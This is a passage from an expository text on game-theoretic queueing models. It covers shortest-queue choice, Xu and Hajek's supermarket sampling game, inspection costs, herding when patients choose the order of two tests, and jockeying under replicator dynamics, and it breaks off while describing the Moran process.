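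### When the shortest queue is slower

When several servers are equally fast and service times are exponential, joining the shortest queue minimises both the customer's own expected delay and the average delay. More generally, this holds when a service never becomes less likely to end the longer it has lasted. In *Deciding Which Queue to Join* (1986), Whitt showed that joining the shortest queue can fail to minimise these delays for other service times.

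For example, suppose 99 patients in 100 need a few seconds with the doctor and the hundredth needs exactly an hour. A queue that lasts long enough for anyone to notice almost certainly has an hour-long case at the front. If there is one patient at clinic A and four at clinic B, B's long case probably started earlier, since people have had time to gather behind it. The three people waiting at B will probably take only seconds each, so a newcomer should join the longer queue.

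Whitt also considered customers who know how long each current service has lasted. Even if they all choose the queue with their own shortest expected delay, they do not always minimise the average delay. *Observing Queues Before Joining* (1994) shows that when everyone else immediately joins the shorter of two queues, a customer can sometimes do better by watching a few arrivals or departures first.

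### The supermarket game

Checking every queue may take too much effort, so in *The Supermarket Game* (Xu and Hajek, 2012) each customer chooses a number L, samples L queues at random and joins the shortest of them. There are N queues, and each server can finish one customer per unit of time on average. Customers arrive at a total rate of Nλ, so λ is also the load. Time in the system costs c per unit, and each sampled queue costs cₛ.

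In a finite system, the length of one queue depends on the lengths of the others, which makes the game hard to solve. Xu and Hajek therefore studied the limit as the number of queues, N, grows, in which the lengths of the sampled queues are independent.

Let r(k) be the fraction of queues with at least k customers, including the one in service, and suppose everyone samples L queues. Now count the customers who are in kth place or further back. A newcomer adds one to this count if all the sampled queues already have at least k − 1 customers, which happens with probability r(k − 1)ᴸ. A departure from any queue with at least k customers reduces the count by one. In steady state the additions and reductions balance, so

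r(k) = λ × r(k − 1)ᴸ,

starting from r(0) = 1. If customers mix between different values of L, the average of r(k − 1)ᴸ over those values takes its place.

When every customer samples one queue, the fraction of queues with at least k customers is r(k) = λᵏ, the same as for a single server. When every customer samples two, r(k) = λ^(2^k − 1), which falls much faster as k grows. At a load of λ = 0.9, 59 per cent of queues have five or more customers if everyone samples one queue, compared with 4 per cent if everyone samples two.

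A customer who samples L queues finds at least k people in every one of them with probability r(k)ᴸ. The expected time in the system is therefore

W(L) = 1 + r(1)ᴸ + r(2)ᴸ + r(3)ᴸ + …,

where the 1 is the customer's own service. Sampling one more queue reduces this by

V(L) = r(1)ᴸ[1 − r(1)] + r(2)ᴸ[1 − r(2)] + ….

Each term is the probability that the first L queues all have at least k customers and the next one has fewer.

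V(L) falls as L rises, because a customer who has already sampled many queues has probably found a short one. Sampling another queue is worthwhile as long as V(L) is greater than cₛ/c. If V(L) equals cₛ/c, the customer is indifferent between sampling L and L + 1 queues. This can happen for only one value of L, so a best response either samples a fixed number of queues or mixes between two consecutive numbers. For example, a customer would never mix between one queue and three, because two would be better than either.

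### How sampling changes with the load

Suppose sampling a queue costs half as much as a unit of time in the system, so cₛ/c = 0.5. If everyone else samples one queue, a second sample saves λ/(1 − λ²) units of time. The saving reaches 0.5 at λ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, so everyone samples one queue up to that load.

If everyone else samples two queues, the second sample saves

(λ − λ²) + (λ³ − λ⁶) + (λ⁷ − λ¹⁴) + …,

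which reaches 0.5 at a load of about 0.68. Between these two breakpoints, customers mix so that the second sample saves exactly 0.5.

| Load (λ) | Share who sample two queues | Mean time after sampling one | Mean time after sampling two | Mean time if everyone sampled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.79 | 1.29 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 76% | 1.93 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
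| 0.7 | 100% | 2.13 | 1.61 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 3.35 | 2.61 | 10 |

A third sample becomes worthwhile at a load of about 0.977. Above that load, customers mix between sampling two queues and sampling three. At this price they never all sample three, because if they did, the third sample would save only about 0.37 units of time, even with the servers almost fully loaded.

The table also shows that customers who sample only one queue gain when others sample a second. At a load of 0.5, they spend 1.79 units of time in the system instead of 2, because long queues become rarer when more people avoid them. Xu and Hajek proved that in the limit of many queues, extra sampling by some customers shortens the expected time of all the others, however many queues those others sample.

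Customers ignore this benefit to others, so they never sample more than is best for the group and may sample less. In the example, a planner would have some customers sample a second queue from a load of about 0.31, but customers only start doing so on their own at 0.41.

### One equilibrium or several

Xu and Hajek proved that the many-queue game has an equilibrium at every load below 1. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to cases where a player may have several best responses.

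They also proved that there is only one equilibrium if λ² is at most 1/2, or a load of up to about 0.71. This is because customers then avoid the crowd, meaning that another sample is worth less when the others sample more queues. Each term of V(L) has the form xᴸ(1 − x), where x is the fraction of queues with at least k customers, and k is different for each term. A term rises with x as long as x is below L/(L + 1), which is never less than 1/2. At these loads, at most half the queues have two or more customers. If others sample more, this fraction falls, and so do the fractions with three or more, four or more and so on. Every term of V(L) therefore falls except the first, which stays the same because r(1) always equals the load.

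At higher loads, x can exceed L/(L + 1), and the term then rises as x falls. Xu and Hajek found several equilibria at a load of 0.999 when cₛ/c is 0.0148 and customers may sample up to 25 queues. There is an equilibrium in which all customers sample the same number of queues for each number from 19 to 24, and a mixed equilibrium between each consecutive pair.

Here a further sample is useful mainly for finding a rare queue with at most one customer. About 2.0 per cent of queues are that short if everyone samples 19 queues, and about 2.5 per cent if everyone samples 24, so a further sample is more likely to find one when others sample more. Customers therefore follow the crowd, sampling more when others do. Their total cost is only about 2 per cent lower in the equilibrium with 24 samples each than in the one with 19.

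The game seems to have more than one equilibrium only when the load is very close to 1 and the sampling cost is low. At a load of 0.99, Xu and Hajek's calculations gave a single equilibrium for every sampling cost. When customers could sample only one or two queues, the calculations suggested a single equilibrium even at a load of 0.999.

Information can also become more valuable as more customers buy it when there are only two queues. Hassin and Roet-Green describe a 1994 model by Hassin and Haviv in which this happens for some parameter values. Customers in the model may pay to learn which of two identical queues is shorter and may later switch between them.

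Customers in the supermarket game may also value their time differently. Xu and Hajek proved that if these values vary continuously, there is an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which customers who value their time more sample at least as many queues as those who value it less. They could not prove that it is the only one.

### From many queues to a few

Real systems have finitely many queues, so the many-queue solution is only approximately an equilibrium for them. Xu and Hajek proved that for any small amount ε, no customer can save more than ε by changing strategy if there are enough queues. Their theorem does not give how many queues a particular ε requires.

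When there are few queues, customers who compare them can lose when others start doing the same. With two servers, if everyone else chooses at random, a customer who compares both queues spends 1/(1 − λ²) units of time in the system on average. The average would be the same if both servers shared a single line, which never leaves a server idle while someone is waiting. Two separate lines sometimes do, even if everyone joins the shorter one, so the average is higher than 1/(1 − λ²) when everyone compares.

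At a load of 0.9, when everyone else picks one of the two queues at random, a customer who does the same spends ten units of time, while one who compares the queues spends 5.26. If everyone compares, they all spend more than 5.26. The lone comparer benefited because other customers sometimes joined the longer queue, which left the other much shorter. With any number of servers, customers who check only one queue are never worse off when others check more.

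Better-informed customers can also harm those with no information. *Approximations for a Queueing Game Model with Join-the-Shortest-Queue Strategy* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) models many identical queues with two kinds of customers. Some see all the queues and join the shortest, which is always empty if there are enough queues. The others can use only their local queue and must decide whether to join without seeing it.

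Informed customers arrive at rate λₛ per queue and multiply an uninformed customer's expected time by 1 + λₛ/μ, because they fill servers that would otherwise be idle. If every clinic is like the earlier one where treatment is worth $30, patients who cannot see the queue join each clinic at a rate of at most three an hour. One informed patient an hour at each clinic reduces that maximum to 2.75 an hour.

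### Paying to inspect one queue

In Hassin and Roet-Green's model, customers who pay to inspect the queue then follow Naor's threshold, while the others join or stay away without looking. In *Queues with inspection cost*, Clarkson, Avrachenkov and Altman (2025) derived simple formulas for the equilibrium probabilities in most cases where the load is below 1.

The $35 clinic with three arrivals an hour illustrates their formulas. Inspecting is useful only if it stops a patient from joining a queue that is too long. If everyone inspects, the clinic never has more than four people. A newcomer finds four there 10.4 per cent of the time and would lose $2.50 by joining then, so inspecting saves 26 cents on average. Everyone therefore inspects if it costs no more than that.

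If nobody inspects, a newcomer finds four or more people at the clinic 31.6 per cent of the time. There are then seven people on average, so joining means spending two hours there and losing $25. Inspecting lets the newcomer avoid that loss, which saves $7.91 on average, so nobody inspects if it costs more than that. If inspecting costs between 26 cents and $7.91, some patients inspect and the rest join without looking, in proportions that make the average saving equal to the cost.

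| Cost of inspecting | Share who inspect | Share who join without looking | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 0% | $16.93 |
| $1 | 53% | 47% | $15.02 |
| $2 | 32% | 68% | $13.26 |
| $4 | 14% | 86% | $10.23 |
| $8 | 0% | 100% | $5.00 |

In this example, nobody stays at home without inspecting the queue, because patients gain $5 on average even if everyone joins. If treatment were worth between $10.71 and $30, a rising inspection cost would first lead some patients to join without inspecting, and then others to stay at home. If it were worth less than $10.71, patients who inspected would join only if the clinic were empty, and the first patients to give up inspecting would stay at home.

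The arrival rate λ similarly affects how many patients inspect the queue. If inspecting costs $1 and treatment is worth $35, everyone joins without looking until λ reaches about 2.2, because long queues are rare. The share who inspect then rises to 81 per cent at λ = 4 and 100 per cent at about λ = 6.2. From about λ = 25, some patients stay at home without looking, because the clinic is nearly always full.

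Hassin and Roet-Green proved that patients' average gain falls as checking the queue gets harder, so a public clinic should make checking as easy as possible. A clinic that wants to treat as many patients as possible may prefer to make it harder. When patients would join a hidden queue anyway, showing it can only put some off. When treatment is barely worth the wait, showing the queue brings in patients who would have stayed at home. Between these two cases, the clinic treats the most patients if checking is possible but takes some effort.

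Clarkson and colleagues asked whether a clinic should spend money on easier inspection or on better treatment. When some patients inspect and the rest join without looking, making inspection a dollar cheaper raises the average gain by more than a dollar, because more patients inspect and the long queues shrink. In the table, cutting the inspection cost from $2 to $1 raises the gain by $1.76. Making treatment worth a dollar more raises the gain by less than a dollar, because more patients then join without looking.

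Raising the value of treatment can leave patients worse off. If inspecting costs $1, the average gain falls from $16.73 to $16.31 as the value of treatment passes $37.50. At that point the threshold rises from four to five, so inspectors now join when they find four people. They gain almost nothing by joining, and they lengthen the queue for others. Clarkson and colleagues saw such a drop in every example they calculated, but could not prove that it always happens.

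When customers inspect queues one at a time, their equilibrium strategy may not have a threshold. In another model by Hassin and Roet-Green, customers decide after each inspection whether to join a queue they have seen or pay to inspect another. In equilibrium, they may join the first queue if it has i people, inspect another if it has i + 1, and join the first if it has i + 2.

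## Patients who need two services and choose the order

A patient who needs two tests must join both queues and can choose only which to join first. Arlotto, Frazelle and Wei (2017) studied this choice, which they call open routing, in *Strategic Open Routing in Service Networks*. Their examples include a clinic where patients can have several tests in any order, a reception with a buffet and a drinks cart, and an amusement park.

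Their main game has two stations with one server each. Station A's service rate μ₁ is lower than station B's rate μ₂. All N patients are present when the clinic opens, and each must visit both stations. They choose where to start without knowing the others' choices. A random draw then decides who goes ahead of whom, and each station serves patients in order of arrival. Service times are fixed, and patients want to finish at both stations as soon as possible.

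In this example, 50 patients are waiting. A serves 0.75 patients a minute and B serves one, so each test takes 80 seconds at A and 60 seconds at B.

### Why patients follow the crowd

If everyone starts at A, that station sends a patient on every 80 seconds. B needs only 60 seconds for each, so nobody waits there. The patient in place j leaves after j tests at A and one at B. The average place is (N + 1)/2, so the average time is

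1/μ₂ + (N + 1)/(2μ₁) = 1 + 34 = 35 minutes.

A patient who starts at B instead has no wait there, but then joins the line at A behind the other 49 and leaves only when A has served all 50, after N/μ₁ = 66.7 minutes.

If everyone starts at B, A is idle for the first minute and then works without a break. The patient in place j leaves after one minute plus j tests at A, so the average is still 35 minutes. A patient who starts at A instead finishes there after 80 seconds, then waits at B behind the other 49 and leaves after N/μ₂ = 50 minutes.

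In both cases, avoiding the crowd means a short first wait and last place in the other queue. When the other patients divide between the stations, the best choice depends on how many start at A:

| Other patients who start at A | Mean time if starting at A (minutes) | Mean time if starting at B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 |
| 10 | 45 | 40.7 |
| 13 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| 14 | 43 | 43.3 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 50.7 |
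| 49 | 35 | 66.7 |

A patient's better first choice switches from B to A when the number of other patients at A rises from 13 to 14.

Each time another patient switches from starting at B to starting at A, starting at A improves by 70 seconds relative to starting at B. For a patient who starts at B, the person who switched used to be ahead in the queue at A half the time and is now always ahead, which adds half a test at A, or 40 seconds. For a patient who starts at A, the person who switched used to be always ahead at B and is now ahead only half the time, which saves 30 seconds.

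The first switch shifts it by only ten seconds, because that switch also ends A's idle first minute. Once enough patients start at A that B's queue empties early, further switches have less effect, but they never make A less attractive. Arlotto and colleagues proved this property, known as decreasing differences, for any N above 2μ₂/μ₁ + 1. In the example, four patients are enough.

### Two stable equilibria, or one

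It is an equilibrium for everyone to start at A if

N ≥ 2μ₁/μ₂ + 1.

Since A is slower than B, the right-hand side is always below three, so three patients are enough at any speeds. For everyone to start at B, the fast station must be less than twice as fast as the slow one, and the group must be large enough:

N ≥ (2μ₁ + μ₂)/(2μ₁ − μ₂).

This requires five patients in the example. If A served only 0.55 patients a minute, it would require 21.

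When B is at least twice as fast as A, starting at A is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Suppose A serves 0.5 patients a minute and the other 49 patients start at B. A patient who joins them takes 52 minutes on average, while one who starts at A takes 50. Joining them takes longer because A is so slow that even a place in the middle of its queue means a long wait. If some of the others start at A instead, starting there becomes even more attractive.

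Decreasing differences also rule out pure equilibria in which the patients divide between the stations. If 14 patients start at A and 36 at B, each patient at A sees 13 others there and would do better at B, while each patient at B sees 14 others at A and would do better there. In general, for a split with x patients at A to be an equilibrium, those at A must prefer A with x − 1 others there, and those at B must prefer B with x others at A. The preference for A would have to weaken as one more person chose it, but it grows stronger. With two clinics that each offer the same single service, the preference for a clinic weakens as more people choose it, so an even split can be an equilibrium.

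In the example's mixed equilibrium, each patient starts at A with probability 0.28. An average of 13.7 of the 49 others then start at A, and either order takes 43.1 minutes. Like the mixed equilibrium of the shuttle game, this one is unstable. If one patient becomes slightly more likely to start at A, all the others strictly prefer to start at A. Arlotto and colleagues proved that this instability is general, and that no equilibrium has some patients mixing while others make a definite choice.

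They also proved that many ways of learning lead to one of the two herds. Patients may respond to what the others did in the last round, to the average of all earlier rounds, or to something in between, as long as old beliefs eventually fade. In the example, all 50 patients eventually start at A if more than 14 do so in any round, and at B if fewer than 14 do. When exactly 14 start at A and everyone responds to the last round, both groups switch, so 36 patients start at A in the next round and eventually all 50 do.

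The tipping point favours the slow station. If all 50 patients choose their first starting point by coin toss, about 25 start at A, and the chance that fewer than 14 do is less than one in a thousand.

### Choosing in turn

Patients no longer herd at B if they choose one after another, see the earlier choices and know their own place in the order. In the only equilibrium with sensible choices at every stage, the first 49 patients start at A and the last starts at B.

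We work backwards, starting with the last patient's choice. If everyone else has started at A, the last patient will be the last to finish there whichever test they take first. Starting at B lets them take that test while they wait for A, so both tests take 66.7 minutes, compared with 67.7 if they start at A. If anyone else has started at B, the last patient does better by starting at A.

Patients earlier in the order have to consider those behind them. If a patient goes to B first, all the later patients will have joined the queue at A before that patient gets there. Arlotto and colleagues call this delayed overtaking. The tenth patient, for example, needs 14.3 minutes by starting at A but would need 66.7 by starting at B. Patients therefore join a long queue at A while the server at B is free, instead of joining the shortest queue.

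### Why herding costs the group little

In either herd, the 50 patients spend a total of 1,750 minutes at the clinic. A planner could reduce this to 1,748.7 by sending one patient to A first and 49 to B first, which keeps A busy from the start. Arlotto and colleagues calculated the best division of 50 patients at nearly 100,000 different speeds of A. It always sent one patient to A first and the rest to B, and herding never took even 0.1 per cent more total time. They also proved that the extra time from herding stays below a fixed limit, however many patients there are.

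An even split, with 25 patients starting at each station, would be much worse, raising the total to about 2,217 minutes, or 44.3 per patient. A needs 66.7 minutes to serve all the patients however they divide. When everyone starts at the same station, the first patient leaves after 2.3 minutes and another follows every 80 seconds. With an even split, nobody leaves for 26 minutes, because patients coming from A have to wait until B has served everyone who started there.

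Arlotto and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy is close to 1. This is true if only pure equilibria are considered, but the price of anarchy is defined by the worst equilibrium, pure or mixed. The mixed equilibrium takes 43.1 minutes per patient, about 23 per cent more than the optimum, and for large groups at these speeds the excess grows to 29 per cent. This equilibrium probably matters little in practice, since a small disturbance would move the group to one of the herds.

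Some patients can also wait a very long time even when the total is low. If everyone starts at A, the last patient stands in one queue for more than an hour. *Strategic Idleness and Dynamic Scheduling in an Open-Shop Service Network*, which grew out of work with a healthcare provider, treats preventing such waits as a separate objective in a system where a scheduler directs the patients. Keeping every server busy whenever someone is waiting is best for measures such as total time, but deliberately leaving a server idle can help prevent very long waits at any one station.

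### Other patients and other stations

Herding remains an equilibrium under several changes to the game. With random service times, Arlotto and colleagues could not calculate exact waits, but they found group sizes large enough to guarantee each equilibrium. If service times are exponential with the rates in the example, nine patients are enough for a herd at A and 18 for a herd at B by their formulas, though smaller groups may herd too.

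Some patients may have a fixed route, perhaps because they dislike one of the tests and want it over with. The others still herd, but the patients with fixed routes can determine which test they start with. In the example, if 14 patients always start at A, everyone else does best to start there too. For B to be the best start for the rest, 36 patients must always start there. The clinic may also have patients who need only one of the tests. Both herds are still equilibria if enough patients need both tests and B is less than twice as fast as A.

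With more than two stations, everyone visiting them in order from slowest to fastest is an equilibrium if the group is large enough. For three stations, five patients are always enough. When everyone follows this order, a queue forms only at the slowest station, and anyone who starts elsewhere joins that queue last. Arlotto and colleagues did not rule out other equilibria in this case.

Van der Meij (2019), in *Strategic Open Routing in Service Systems with a Shared Station*, considered a clinic where every patient needs one test at a shared station and another at one of two other stations. If the shared station is the slowest and the group is large enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to start there. When the other two stations were much slower, only about four of 50 patients started at the shared station in simulations with arrivals six seconds apart.

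### A steady stream of patients

The pull of the crowd vanishes if patients arrive in a steady stream that both stations can handle. Suppose they arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ below μ₁, service times are exponential, and nobody can see the queues. Every patient passes through both stations, so each station receives λ patients a minute whatever order they choose. By a theorem of F. P. Kelly, patients reaching either station find the usual long-run distribution of queue lengths there, whether it is their first stop or their second. Both orders therefore take

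1/(μ₁ − λ) + 1/(μ₂ − λ)

on average. With the same rates as before, this is 3.3 minutes at λ = 0.25, six minutes at λ = 0.5 and 23.3 minutes at λ = 0.7.

A patient's total time does not depend on what the other patients do, so every patient is always indifferent between the two orders. Everyone starting at A, everyone starting at B, and any mixture of the two are equilibria. These equilibria are the same for any arrival rate below 0.75. The proof by Arlotto and colleagues leaves out the time for the patient's own two tests, but that time is the same in either order.

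In the opening rush, the whole crowd has joined the queue at A by the time a patient finishes at B. When patients arrive in a steady stream, some join the queue at A and others leave it while the patient is at B, and its average length stays the same.

The result depends on exponential service times, as Kim and Kim (2024) proved in *An analysis of the equilibrium strategies for route-choosing customers* with a counterexample in which service times are fixed. The order can then matter. For example, if everyone starts at A, patients leave A at least 80 seconds apart and service at B takes only 60, so nobody coming from A waits at B, but someone who goes straight to B may find it busy. In simulations with other service-time distributions, Kim and Kim found some cases with three equilibria, some with a single pure equilibrium and some with a single mixed one.

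### Patients who arrive one after another

Many clinics are busiest when they open, so their arrivals fall between a single crowd and a steady stream. Arlotto and colleagues expected herding whenever patients arrive faster than either station can serve them. They tested this by simulation because the equilibrium would be prohibitively difficult to work out, even for highly intelligent customers.

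Each simulated round has 50 patients. They arrive γ minutes apart on average, with patient i arriving at a random time between iγ − φ and iγ + φ. When φ is zero, each patient's arrival time is the same in every round, so the order of arrival is too. B serves one patient a minute on average, and all service times are exponentially distributed. The simulations covered all 120 combinations of six values of γ from 0.001 to 1, five values of φ from 0 to 1 and four speeds of A from 0.1 to 0.75. Each combination had 100 trials of 250 rounds.

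In the first round, patients choose an order at random. After each round, they learn how long they took and how long they would have taken in the other order if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. They average these times for each order and choose the order with the lower average in the next round.

Three bachelor's theses at Erasmus University Rotterdam repeated the simulation: van der Meij's, Ayala's *Strategic Open Routing With Different Disutilities Between Waiting Lines* (2019) and Zoutendijk's *The Influence of Non-Strategic Customers in Service Networks* (2019). With fixed arrival times, the mean number of patients starting at A in the last round was:

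| Minutes between arrivals | Arlotto and colleagues, A at 0.75 | Ayala, A at 0.75 | Zoutendijk, A at 0.75 | Van der Meij, A at 0.75 | Arlotto and colleagues, A at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 46.5 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.2 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| 0.75 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 36.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 |

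When A serves 0.75 patients a minute, fewer patients start there as arrivals spread out. When it serves 0.5, almost everyone starts there however far apart the arrivals are. Congestion explains only part of this difference. With arrivals half a minute apart, patients arrive at 2.7 times the rate the faster A can serve, and 45.2 start there. With arrivals a minute apart, they arrive at only twice the rate the slower A can serve, yet 47.5 start there. Each extra person ahead in line adds a longer wait at a slower station.

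Even with a minute between arrivals, patients in the simulation come faster than A, the slow station, can serve them, so its queue keeps growing until the last patient arrives. The simulation therefore does not reach the conditions of the steady stream. It shows that herding weakens while A is still overloaded, but it does not test whether every mixture is an equilibrium at lower arrival rates.

Ayala's and Zoutendijk's results are close to the original ones. Ayala found no significant differences, and the means Zoutendijk compared are all within 1.5 patients of the original ones. Van der Meij found clearly stronger herding. To save computing time, van der Meij stopped a trial once all patients had chosen the same order in 50 rounds. This rule favours herding, but it may not account for the whole difference at a gap of one minute, where a quarter of the trials still ended with 41 or fewer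 patients at A. Van der Meij also suggests that the original paper may have left out some detail of the simulation.

### Who leaves the herd

Ayala's results show that late arrivals are the most likely to start at B. With A at 0.75 and a gap of a quarter of a minute, all of the first ten patients started at A, but only 5.9 of the last ten did. Almost everyone who started at B was among the last ten. This fits the sequential game, where the risk of starting at B comes from people further back in the order, because late arrivals have few people behind them. With a gap of one minute, some early patients also started at B, and only 8.3 of the first ten started at A.

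Herding is stronger when no patient can count on arriving late. With a gap of 0.1 minutes, raising φ from zero to one minute shuffles much of the arrival order in each round. In the original simulation, this change raised the mean number of patients starting at A from 46.2 to 49.2.

When patients arrive almost together and in random order, with γ = 0.001 and φ = 0.75, conditions are close to those of the first game. With A at 0.75, all patients started at A in more than 90 of the 100 trials and all started at B in the rest. Ayala's split was 98 to 2. With A at 0.25 or 0.5, where starting at A is dominant in the first game, every trial ended with a herd at A. These counts measure how often learning leads to each herd from a random start, not the probabilities in any patient's strategy.

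A herd at B sometimes forms from a random start, probably because service times are random. With fixed service times, this should almost never happen. In an unlucky first round, the tests at A can take so long, or those at B so little time, that starting at B looks better. All the patients experience the same round, so many of them can reach that conclusion at once, and starting at B actually becomes better once enough of them do it.

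When Zoutendijk had 10 or 20 patients, newly picked each round, choose their starting station at random, the rest herded more strongly. With A at 0.75, fixed arrival times and a gap of a quarter of a minute, the number who would start at A rose from 46.4 to 47.8 with 10 random choosers and to 50 with 20. Zoutendijk attributes this to random choices making a large majority at B unlikely, so that starting at A is less risky. Another possible reason comes from the sequential game, where the last patient gains by starting at B only if everyone else has started at A. With 10 or more random choosers, this almost never happens.

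A small change in preferences can have a larger effect than random choosers do. Ayala varied how much a minute of waiting at the second station counted relative to a minute at the first. With A at 0.75, fixed arrival times and a gap of one minute, 36 patients started at A when both waits counted equally. The number fell to 27 when the second wait counted 5 per cent less and rose to 42.5 when it counted 5 per cent more. At this gap the two orders must take nearly the same time for many patients, so the simulated number is a poor guide to what real patients would do.

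The herds are much more robust when everyone is present at the start. In the example with 50 patients and fixed service times, Ayala's formula shows that the herd at A remains an equilibrium until a minute of waiting at the second station counts only about half as much as a minute at the first. The corresponding formula for the herd at B omits a term and gives almost the same limit. Restoring that term raises the limit to about 0.62.

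### Learning what the other order would have cost

Ayala's program tells each simulated patient how long the other order would have taken. It calculates this by replaying each round once for every patient, with that patient's order reversed and all the service times unchanged. Real patients would know less, because they see the result of only one order per visit.

This information matters because patients always choose the order with the lower average. Without the replay, they would get no new results for the other order. Someone who once had a bad visit after starting at A might keep starting at B and never discover that A had become the better choice. A more realistic learning rule would have patients sometimes try the order that looks worse, or hear about it from others.

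The missing information should matter least in a large opening crowd, because trying the wrong order once takes 50 or 66.7 minutes instead of an average of 35. It should matter more when arrivals are spread out, because the two orders then take nearly the same time and a patient would need many visits to tell them apart. The simulated patients have 250 results for each order, far more than someone who visits a clinic twice a year would have.

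In the Bonn road experiment, students who saw the travel times on both roads behaved much like those who saw only the time on their own road. This is somewhat reassuring, but the students made 200 trips, could try both roads with little to lose, and were playing a game in which people gain by avoiding the crowd.

The direct evidence that people herd in open routing is anecdotal. Arlotto and colleagues mention guests who flock to the buffet before getting a drink, and theme-park visitors who rush to the most popular rides. Both behaviors would be sensible in their model, but the guests may be hungry, and the visitors may want to make sure they get on the ride they came for.

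### Choosing when to arrive

Real patients can also avoid a rush by coming at another time. *Game of arrivals at a two queue network with heterogeneous customer routes* (2023) studies how two groups of customers choose when to arrive if their routes through two queues are fixed. In one version, both groups start at the same queue and leave from different ones. In the other, they start at different queues and leave from the same one.

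Different groups arrive in separate, consecutive periods when there is a single queue, but with two queues their arrival periods can overlap, and one group may arrive in two periods with a break between them. In one setting, the equilibrium takes eight forms depending on the parameters. The number of forms may grow rapidly in larger networks, which would make the equilibrium hard to find even if patients could not choose the order of their tests.

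## Customers who move to another queue when the wait is too long

Patients at Naor's clinic can count the people ahead of them, so nobody who joins has a reason to leave later. Customers who cannot see the queue may join a slow one and then switch to another, which queueing theorists call jockeying. *Chronicles of Jockeying in Queuing Systems* (Kiggundu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most models, customers switch when another queue is shorter than their own by a set number of people, so they must know the length of both.

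In *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton studied customers who decide in advance where to go and how long to wait there. Their example is a student looking for a seat in a library with several floors. The student might start at the top, wait a while, and go down a floor if no seat becomes free. How well this works depends on where the other students start and how long they are willing to wait.

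### Orders and waiting limits

A strategy in this model is an order in which to visit the service centres and a maximum wait at each. In the library, the floors are the centres and the seats are the servers. A customer who gets a server within the maximum wait stays until the service ends. Otherwise, the customer moves to the next centre, or leaves without service if there are no more to try. A customer's cost is the total waiting time, plus the service time if customers mind it, plus a penalty for leaving without service.

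The simplest example has two centres, the first with 20 servers and the second with ten. Each server can finish 0.5 customers per unit of time, so the centres' capacities are 10 and 5. Ten customers arrive per unit of time, and there are two strategies:

| Strategy | First stop | Second stop |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the first centre | Wait up to 3 units | Wait up to 9 units at the second centre |
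| Start at the second centre | Wait up to 6 units | Wait up to 6 units at the first centre |

The penalty for leaving without service is 10. In one version, customers also have to travel, taking 7 units of time to reach the first centre and 6 to reach the second. Going from the first centre to the second takes 15, and going back takes 4. Knight and colleagues represent each journey as a stop at an extra centre with no servers, where the maximum wait equals the travel time.

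In their simulations of this version, the two strategies do equally well when 55.6 per cent of customers start at the first centre. A calculation by hand gives almost the same answer. The second centre is one unit of time nearer, so in equilibrium customers must wait about one unit longer there. The first centre receives 5.56 customers per unit of time, well below its capacity of 10, so almost nobody waits. The second receives 4.44, close to its capacity of 5, and the standard formula for a queue with ten servers, adjusted for the six-unit limit, gives a mean wait of 1.0 there.

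This shortcut works because hardly anyone reaches their limit. When many people do, each centre also receives customers who have given up elsewhere, and these customers do not arrive as a Poisson process. Customers in the same line may also have different limits. *On First Come, First Served Queues with Two Classes of Impatient Customers* (2017) explains that describing even a single queue would then require listing the type of customer in each position. That paper avoids the problem by tracking the waiting time instead of the people in line. In the jockeying model, the way customers move between queues also depends on everyone's strategy, and no formula for the average costs is known.

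### Replicator dynamics

A simulation can estimate the average cost of each strategy for a given split of the population among the strategies. Finding an equilibrium also requires a rule for changing the split. Knight and colleagues imagine a large population outside the system, with a share xₛ of it using strategy s. If customers arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ, those who use strategy s arrive at rate xₛλ.

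The rules come from evolutionary biology, where successful types have high fitness. Here low costs are good, so the model converts the expected cost of a strategy into a fitness:

fₛ = e^(−κ × expected cost).

The number κ determines how strongly differences in cost affect the population. At κ = 0.2, the value in most of the examples, costs of 2, 7 and 12 give fitnesses of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.09.

Replicator dynamics is a rule by which a strategy's share grows when its fitness is above average. If φ is the average fitness of the population, the share changes at the rate

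dxₛ/dt = xₛ(fₛ − φ).

A computer can simulate the rule by repeatedly calculating the fitnesses and moving every share a small step Δt in the direction the formula gives. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) describes how imitation can produce the same equation. From time to time, each person compares results with someone chosen at random and, if the other person is doing better, copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

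The shares stop changing at a rest point. The example with two strategies has three rest points. One is the mixture in which both strategies have the same fitness. The other two are the populations in which everyone uses the same strategy, because nobody uses the other strategy and so nobody can imitate it.

Knight and colleagues call all three points equilibria and write that nobody has an incentive to change at a stable population, their term for any rest point. In the version with travel times, this is true only of the mixture, so neither pure population is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone starts at the second centre, ten customers per unit of time arrive at a centre that can serve five. Each travels for six units and waits for almost six more, and half of them then travel another four to the first centre. They need about 14 units on average to get a server, while a customer who went straight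 to the first centre would need about seven. If everyone starts at the first centre, the average is about 8.7 units, and a customer who went to the second would need six.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) states that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of replicator dynamics, but not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A rest point must be a Nash equilibrium if it is stable, meaning that a population that starts close enough to it stays close, or if the shares converge to it from a start in which every strategy is in use. A simulation that starts with every strategy in use should therefore avoid settling at rest points that are not Nash equilibria, provided that it estimates the fitnesses accurately and runs for long enough.

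### The Moran process

Replicator dynamics treats the population as infinite, so chance plays no part in it. The Moran process, which P. A. P. Moran introduced in genetics in 1958, follows a fixed number M of individuals. Let vₛ be the number who use strategy s. Each step has two parts:

1. Choose an individual to copy. The probability that this individual uses strategy s is vₛfₛ divided by the sum of the same product over all strategies.
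2. Choose an individual to remove, with everyone equally likely, and replace that individual with the copy.

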